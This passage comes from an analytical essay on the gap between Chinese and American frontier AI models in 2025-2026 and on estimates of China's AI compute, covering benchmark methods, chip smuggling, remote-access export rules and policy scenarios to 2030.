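| July 16, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

By these figures, the American lead grew during 2025 and then shrank slightly. R1's gap was smaller than the four-month minimum that Epoch had calculated earlier from older scores. In points, even Kimi K3 was further behind the American leader than R1 had been. All five gaps understate the usual American lead because they were measured on the days the Chinese models were released. The day before K3's release, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was seven months behind.

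The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. If the American scores are right, K3 would be seven months behind at the low end and less than three at the high end. Estimates of the lead that differ by a month or two may therefore be consistent with each other.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. Much of the discrepancy comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on some widely used public benchmarks, for example 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% against 78%. Keeping a test private prevents developers from tuning a model to its tasks, deliberately or not,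 as they can with public benchmarks.

Epoch's scores support CAISI's estimate of eight months, putting V4 Pro 8.5 months behind, or 6.5 with the one-point allowance. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, which lessens the concern that it might favor the policy of the Commerce Department, to which both it and BIS belong. But Epoch's scores also show that a better Chinese model was available. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released four days before V4 Pro, was five months behind. Eight months is therefore a good estimate for DeepSeek's model but probably too long for China as a whole.

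CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag of six months. The agency judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by another Chinese company, Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks the lag was four months. Z.ai itself had ranked the model between two Anthropic models from April and May.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), so the gap between open and closed models is a rough check on the American lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once it is statistically plausible that it outscores the older closed model. If the open model's central score must be higher, the same data give a gap of six months. The Decoder reported that Britain's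 AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

### What Stanford's 2.7% means

The most quoted figure for the American lead is a percentage, not a number of months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a university institute, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

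On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The 39-point gap between the two models therefore means odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56% of their direct comparisons.

The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464. It has no such meaning because the ratings, like temperatures in Celsius, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the differences between them are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage lead would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the percentage lead would grow to 8.4%, even though users' votes would be the same.

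The gap in win rates has narrowed a lot since 2023. In May of that year GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, as Fortune (2026) reported, so GPT-4 should have won at least 85% of the time. Most of the narrowing came by February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 0.4%, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is equivalent to a win rate of about 51% for the American model. But the American lead on Arena was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, and the lead also grew in Epoch's data.

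On Arena, people ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. Two models that both handle ordinary requests well will split the votes, even if only one can do research mathematics. In mid-March 2026 the best Chinese model on Epoch's scale was ten points and about seven months behind the best American one. Epoch had no score for ByteDance's model, so the two comparisons use different Chinese models, but that probably explains only part of the difference between a gap that is "effectively closed" and one of seven months.

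### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters (the values that training adjusts), which made it by far the largest open-weight model. It ranked first in Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites, and cost 40% less than the Anthropic model just below it in the general ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the United States' "commanding lead" was gone.

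Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested the handling of long documents, cyber skills or serious mathematics.

The same analyst then calculated the gap in several ways:

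| Method | Gap for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, American models just above and below K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, American models just above and below K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward-looking, trends of Moonshot and Z.ai | just under 9 months |
| ECI, forward-looking, trend of all the best Chinese models | 11 months |

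The first four figures are backward-looking and differ mainly because they use different indexes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, sets the weights of its index by hand and gives 58% to agent tasks and short programming jobs. scaling01 considers this index a fair measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general capability. Someone who fears that companies will switch to a cheaper Chinese coding assistant might reasonably prefer it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

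Trend lines give longer gaps than comparisons between neighboring models because they smooth out a single strong release. This smoothing is sensible if K3 was a lucky jump, but misleading if K3 marked the start of lasting faster progress.

The forward-looking figures count from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview through a program called Glasswing instead of a general release. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos, so scaling01 derived one of about 161, which is close to two estimates by other analysts. scaling01 then extended the trends for Chinese models, which reach that score between December 2026 and March 2027. Together, the 90% intervals around these dates cover leads of about seven to fourteen months.

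The time Chinese developers took to pass earlier American models gives a rough check on such forecasts. By September 2026, they had passed ten of the American models that set records on Epoch's scale from September 2024 onward. They took six and a half months on average, ranging from just under four (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to just over nine (o3). This average is somewhat too low because it leaves out three later American models that no Chinese model had passed by then, one of which was already six months old. Nine months for Mythos would be slow but within that range, while eleven would be the longest wait of the reasoning era.

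A week after the release, the British and American testing centers published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. In one test, a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the results as proof that the United States still led. They show a clear lead in cyber attack, but K3's hacking score is weak evidence of its ability in programming or mathematics.

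### Models that American companies hold back

All these comparisons use only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, only on June 9. The United States may therefore be further ahead than public scores suggest. Epoch AI says its estimate for open models may be too low because some models are unreleased and because open models do worse on private tests.

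Counting Mythos from February 24 adds only nine days to the backward-looking gap for K3, because OpenAI released a model better than K3 on March 5. It adds six weeks to the forward-looking gap, because China has to match Mythos itself. Chinese companies also use their models internally before releasing them, so only the difference between the two countries' delays affects the gap, and scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing might add a month.

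A new American model does not always restore the gap with Chinese models, though people tend to assume it will. In July, Axios named Claude Opus 5 as one that might. Anthropic released it eight days after K3, but it scored slightly below Fable 5 on Epoch's scale, so it did not advance the American frontier. Epoch's scores stop on September 1 and leave out the models that both countries released in the autumn.

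### Estimates from late 2026

The more recent figures conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, tracks the percentage by which the best Chinese models trail American ones. The gap was usually between 10% and 15% in the year before June 2026, but fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that it was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months.

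In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a much larger number. Export controls, still-immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. A day later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted three American frontier companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones. The number of companies affects the measurement because analysts compare the best model from each country, and a country with more serious contenders has more chances to produce an unexpectedly strong model.

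The 3% and nine-month figures are compatible. The first compares test scores from the autumn, and it will look small whenever both countries do well on the tests. The second is a forecast, meant as a warning about how the gap could change. A fair summary of the measurements is that the best Chinese models were about four to seven months behind on broad tests in the spring and summer of 2026, less in everyday coding and more in the hardest mathematics and cyber attacks. There is a separate dispute about whether a lead of that size is worth much.

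### How Washington read the two Chinese surprises

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Few people in the West had heard of the company, but within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. Sacks said people had thought Chinese models were years behind, then realized they were only months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. An American AI executive quoted by the House committee on China put the lead at closer to three months than the 18 that some in the industry claimed, according to Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates*.

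R1's release changed people's estimates of the American lead more than it changed the lead itself. Some of the shock came from learning that those estimates had been too high. The gap Epoch measured had never exceeded 14 months, so anyone who believed in a lead of two or three years was already wrong before the release.

After R1, Sacks blamed overly strict export rules for helping Chinese technology companies. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that after K3, which he called "concerning", he instead blamed regulation at home, including bans on new data centers and proposals for government approval of new models. Both explanations support the policy he already favored, and a benchmark score isn't enough to establish either of them.

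### Whether a small gap means the controls failed

Critics of the controls argue that the United States restricted chips to stay ahead in AI, yet after four years China is a few months behind. *Where Are They Now*, by eyeonchina, concludes that on the face of it the controls have not created a significant gap at the frontier. The essay relies on Stanford's 2.7% figure and DeepSeek V4's coding results, which are among the more flattering measures for China, but its conclusion also holds on better measures. The gap shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about five in mid-2026, while the controls were in place.

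Some critics argue that a scarcity of chips made Chinese developers more efficient. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give this some support. The American company xAI introduced Grok 3 four weeks after DeepSeek released R1. The two models have almost the same ECI score, but Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train. Most of the leading Chinese models of 2025 used between a tenth and a hundredth of the compute of the big American ones, although several of the American figures are speculative.

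But a chip shortage is evidently not necessary for that kind of efficiency. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had no trouble buying chips, released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that used about as much training compute as R1 and scored slightly higher. DeepSeek had released R1 seven months earlier. Moonshot seems to have caught up partly by making K3 bigger, not only by using compute efficiently. K3 is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 thinks it is also larger than some of the American models it beat.

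Defenders of the controls answer that China's models should be compared with those it would have built with all the chips it wanted. Chinese developers do describe chips as a constraint. Miller noted that DeepSeek's founder complained about the chip bans, and Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories, particularly startups, were short of compute because of export controls and limited capital, but only the first reason counts in favor of the policy. Complaints are also weak evidence, since every AI company wants more chips, including the American ones.

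The defenders' argument depends on how much a Chinese laboratory would gain from more compute. Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. In early July 2026, just before Moonshot released K3, Meta and xAI released models that scored about three points below K3 on Epoch's scale. France's Mistral, also free to buy American chips, was much further back that spring. If unrestricted companies can be as far behind as Moonshot or further, Moonshot's five-month lag doesn't prove that a shortage of chips is holding it back. A defender could reply that Moonshot must be unusually good to beat Meta with fewer chips, and would be dangerous if it had more.

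### Distillation

Supporters of the controls also attribute part of China's progress to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Defense One (2026) reported. OpenAI told the House committee that month that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still attempting distillation, and the White House warned about it in April.

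If distillation explains much of the progress, the small gap is weaker evidence about the effect of chip controls than the critics think. A laboratory that learns from a finished American model needs much less compute than the original required. CNAS (2026) describes distillation as one way Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power, along with smuggling, remote access and espionage. On that account, the controls do hurt Chinese developers, but distillation reduces the damage. It would also make them dependent on American models.

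Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. The analyst scaling01 looked for signs of it in rates of progress and found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since roughly August to October 2025. The analyst rightly didn't trust this as evidence. Followers have an easier task because the leader has already shown which directions work, and developers can also tune their models to the kinds of tasks on a popular index.

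The three companies that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude also have a mixed record. Moonshot had the best Chinese model of summer 2026 on Epoch's scale, but MiniMax's June model was almost ten points below it. Alibaba, which Anthropic had not accused, was less than a point behind Moonshot by August. Alibaba may also have distilled American models, and Anthropic either didn't notice or didn't disclose it. Still, if access to Claude were the main reason Chinese models perform well, the three accused companies would probably have done better as a group than the others.

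### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful evidence would show how much better a Chinese laboratory's model gets when the same team trains it by the same method with, say, ten times the computing power. Moonshot's K3 was about five points behind Fable 5. If ten times the compute had added five points, the chip shortage could account for the whole gap. If it had added one point, more chips would have narrowed the gap by less than a month. Moonshot probably has a good idea of the answer from its smaller training runs, but it has little reason to publish it. Records of models that Chinese companies delayed or abandoned for lack of chips would also help, and would be more convincing than a founder's general complaint.

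Changes in the supply of chips offer another test. If a lack of compute is holding Chinese developers back, their progress should slow some months after Washington closes a source of compute and pick up after it opens one. The approval of H200 sales in January 2026 and the remote-access rule of November are both such changes, although the number of chips that arrive matters more than the date of a rule. If the gap widened to nine months in 2027, that would fit the defenders' view, but it would be hard to credit the chip rules alone, because American companies and the government are also cracking down on distillation.

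Comparing companies could help with that problem. A crackdown on distillation should mostly slow the companies that relied on American models, while a shortage of chips should slow the companies with the least compute, whatever they trained on. Analysts would need to know how much compute each company has and to compare their models on private benchmarks, because a company under pressure can keep raising its public scores after its real progress has slowed.

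## How much AI computing power China can use

In early 2026 Chinese companies could use about as much computing power as 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed count by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. This is his central estimate, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and he said he would be shocked if it proved very precise.

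The controls affect compute more directly than they affect anything else. Refusing a license keeps chips out of China immediately, whereas any effect on Chinese models comes later and is hard to separate from the effects of talent, money and distillation. But outsiders know much less about China's compute than about its models, which anyone can test, because very few people can count the chips.

### Adding up the chips

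An analyst can update the count once a year. The starting point is the number of chips in China a year earlier. The analyst subtracts the ones their owners have retired and adds the new ones:

chips in China now = chips a year ago − retired chips + domestic output + licensed imports + diverted imports

compute stock = chips in China now + chips rented abroad

Estimates of the computing power China can use need to count rented chips separately from purchased ones, because a company loses access to rented chips when the contract ends or a government forbids the rental.

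ChinaTalk's analyst added up everything Chinese companies had acquired since 2020, in units that the next part explains:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

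The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company reports and sales data. The analyst estimated smuggled and rented chips by running simulations, in which a computer draws a plausible value for each unknown thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. These chips make up about half of the estimate, and the evidence for them is the weakest. After a single criminal case against people accused of diverting servers made by the American company Supermicro, he raised his figure for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

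He didn't subtract retired chips, but this has probably made little difference so far. IFP, a Washington think tank, says developers have kept using older chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. The oldest Nvidia chips in ChinaTalk's count, the A100 and A800, make up less than 4% of the total, so even if all of them had failed, the total would still round to 2.7 million. Old chips make up so little of the total because the stock grows quickly. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, the stock from four years ago is less than 1% of today's. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5 times a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), so retirements will gradually matter more.

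ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run the models they offer, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two authors are colleagues, but they compared results only after they had finished. The match is reassuring, though two estimates this uncertain can agree by luck, and the second author admitted that his method involved even more guesswork than the first.

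### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

AI chips differ so much in power that a plain count is nearly useless. A chip's power in H100-equivalents is the number of simple 8-bit calculations it can do per second, divided by the number an H100 can do. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5. ChinaTalk counted nearly 2 million legally imported chips, but together they equal only 460,000 H100s because Nvidia had weakened most of them for the Chinese market. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported, using Epoch AI data, that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by compute.

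The unit is better suited to training than to running finished models, because running them depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20, which makes up most of China's legal imports, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk's analyst thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users. Counting each H20 as a full H100 for that purpose, and changing nothing else, would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index for running models that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Huawei's chips may also fall short of their advertised speed in practice.

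Some analysts measure computing power in gigawatts of electricity instead. This is a rough measure, but every working chip needs power, and outsiders can often estimate a building's power supply even when they cannot see what is inside. The world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so one gigawatt powers roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

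That conversion can be very inaccurate for China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. But their figures cover all data centers, including those full of ordinary servers, and a Chinese AI chip typically does less work for the same electricity. Comparing gigawatts can therefore make China look closer to the United States in AI compute than it is. Everlyn et al. also report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

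### Four summaries of one count

Suppose the United States has 21 million H100-equivalents and China has 3 million, and both then double their stock:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 million | 42 million |
| China | 3 million | 6 million |
| Ratio | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Difference | 18 million | 36 million |

If the United States and China both double their stock of AI computing power, an official who wants to preserve the American advantage can report that the ratio between them hasn't changed, or even that the lead in chips has doubled. But if the aim is to limit what China can do, the official has to report that China can now use twice as much computing power. At the rate the world's stock has grown since 2022, doubling would take about seven months.

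Whether the ratio or the absolute stock is the better measure depends on whether the task grows. If training a model takes 300,000 H100-equivalents, China could train ten such models at once before its stock doubled and twenty afterward. But if frontier developers also double the size of their training runs, China can still train only ten models of the new size at once. The ratio is therefore the natural measure for a race to build the best model, while the absolute stock is more informative about jobs of a fixed size, such as simulating a weapon or running an existing surveillance system.

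The real figures also look different depending on how they are summarized. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are more than four times what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025, and about 14% of a world stock of 20 million. If the United States had 75% of that stock, as Epoch estimated for the end of 2025, it had a little over five times as much computing power as China. The largest Chinese data center that analysts have studied closely has about a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American one.

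The world share and the ratio also depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. ChinaTalk's count of rented compute includes a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Those chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI says that its ownership data do not track use, and that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. *Geopolitics of AI*, also from Epoch AI, uses customs data, which go by location. It reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. ChinaTalk's figures are similar when rented chips are left out, which lowers China's share from 14% to 9% and raises the American advantage from about 5:1 to about 8:1.

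No one can say which is closer to the truth without knowing how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the number between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is based on how much compute the big American cloud companies own and how much of it American AI laboratories use, and nobody seems to think the real number is near it. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

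### The largest site

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show how much power the building can use. Four buildings had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Vapor above a cooling tower and the blurred color of turning fans suggested that some of the buildings were in use, and the researchers concluded that three of the four were running.

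They then assumed that each building was filled with the Huawei chips on sale about four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. By that estimate, this one American site has around two-fifths as much compute as ChinaTalk found for all Chinese companies together.

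Horinger also shows why power capacity is a misleading measure of computing power. If its four buildings are about the same size, the three in use have capacity for roughly 215 megawatts. That is 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with a world average of about 0.7 kilowatts.

The size of the largest site matters because developers prefer to train a model on chips that are close together. But the 7% figure overstates the overall gap, because it partly reflects how Huawei chose to distribute its chips. By August 2026 Horinger had received only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. If every 910C sold by the end of March 2026 were at one site, it would have about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or some 60% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese data centers may be slightly larger than Horinger. Chinese companies have also been able to rent bigger clusters abroad than they can get at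 home. ChinaTalk's analyst doubts that chips rented abroad are much use for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel that far. That seems too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with one another rather than with China.

### How many chips were diverted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of all the compute physically in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute there.

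Epoch's researchers made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The researchers guessed, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. That rate alone would put the total at about 1.2 million, but allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China lowered the median to 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells, and gives 700,000.

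Nearly everything depends on the detection rate. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and found no evidence that would settle the matter.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents is well inside Epoch's range. Their agreement should not add much confidence, because ChinaTalk's analyst took his 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch's researchers built the gray-market half of their model on CNAS's work.

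Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade seldom agree, but a gap that large needs an explanation, and smuggling of AI servers would explain it.

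The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The figure is based on the firm's own supply chain data, which it sells to subscribers, and the report presents trade statistics as public support. China reports 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, but the gap also means that the servers passed through other countries on the way. Those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the analysts know of only one kind of server that costs so much.

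At the world average of 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts is a little over 2 million H100-equivalents. That is above the top of Epoch's range, but Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis's runs nearly to the end of 2026. Epoch estimates that about 160,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. If smuggling tripled again in 2026, the total by the end of that year would be about 2.1 million, so both estimates could be right.

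The public evidence for this much smuggling in 2026 is incomplete. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year. Epoch counted the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000, less than half of what a tripling requires. SemiAnalysis believes that the largest flow goes through the United States, but its evidence for this is private.

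### Megaspeed and the hearings

Megaspeed is a Singapore company with close ties to China. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In late 2025, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's stock at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000.

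Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, though it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch estimates that the 50,000 chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, which is more than Huawei has running at Horinger, one of China's biggest data centers. Neither Nvidia nor the US government could say for certain whether the chips were in Malaysia or China.

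Where the chips were may not matter much for China's total computing power, because Chinese companies had the use of them either way. They belong with the rented chips if Alibaba used them in Malaysia, and with the diverted chips if someone shipped them to China, so an analyst could mistakenly count them twice. Location matters a great deal for the controls, because the US can cut off access to rented chips but can't take back smuggled ones.

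Two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China. If they are right, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch estimates all smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. The claim is unproven, and some of those chips may be Megaspeed's.

On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) called the answers evasive and considered that number the main thing the December hearings should have established. McGuire works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and favors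 tighter controls. But opponents of tighter controls need the number just as much, because Nvidia's long-standing claim that there was no evidence of smuggling was an argument against further rules.

Even a cooperative witness might not have been able to answer fully, because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors. The government's records are also incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS can learn from license applications and export filings how many chips a company has shipped over time, but not how many are at a given site today. Most owners don't have to keep an inventory for BIS. The exception is a small group of approved data centers, which report twice a year.

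### The remote-access rule

BIS announced its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and published it three days later. The rule limits what Chinese companies may rent abroad and requires a license for AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to McGuire. A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List.

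The rule has threatened more of China's compute at once than any other control. Rented chips were the largest category in ChinaTalk's count, and analysts expected it to grow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the rule and is presumably obsolete.

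The market reacted quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks held back loans. These reactions don't show how much compute Chinese companies have lost, because tenants with existing contracts may keep their chips for months and BIS may grant licenses.

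Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may also legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, and McGuire adds that sellers need no license to supply AI chips to Chinese firms there. If Chinese tenants move from Malaysia to the United States, the number of chips they rent stays the same, but the American stock, measured by location, goes up. The ratio would then improve even though China had lost no computing power.

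Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on remote access into law so that a later administration could not withdraw them on its own. McGuire expects Congress to pass three other measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, off the Chinese market for at least 18 months.

### Two policies and the ratio in 2030

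*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how two opposite policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the rule on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales. In the transactional scenario, it lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large American cloud providers.

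| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional policy | 7 | 5 | 3 |

If the American stock is about the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would have some 40% less compute in 2027 under strict enforcement than in the other scenario. The figure is plausible because it depends on cutting off smuggled and rented chips, which Grunewald estimates make up almost half of China's compute.

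By 2030, the output of Chinese chip factories affects the ratio as much as American policy does. Strict enforcement with strong Chinese output gives a ratio of 5, and so does a transactional policy with weak output. Supporters and opponents of strict controls disagree mainly about whether the controls increase Chinese output. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner. If they are right, Washington's choice of policy (the row in the table) also affects Chinese output (the column). A strict policy would then tend to produce strong Chinese output and a ratio of 5, when a transactional policy might have achieved the same ratio while American companies collected the revenue.

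Supporters of strict controls can answer that China will build up its chip industry whatever the US does. On that view, strict enforcement gives a ratio of 17 instead of 5 if China's factories disappoint, and 5 instead of 3 if they succeed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, makes roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia, so supporters can also argue that strong output by 2030 would take an enormous expansion.

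Rhodium expects a muddled mix of the two policies. Its ratios also don't measure absolute amounts of compute. China could have far more compute at a ratio of 17 in 2030 than at a ratio of 6 today, because both stocks will have grown for four years.

### Whether diversion means that the controls fail

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the controls. The case for this view has since become stronger. Epoch's median estimate is that about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025 was there illegally, and smugglers bring in the chips that the controls are supposed to keep out. Grunewald estimates that the roughly 40,000 H200s that had entered under license by November 2026 were fewer than the chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed.

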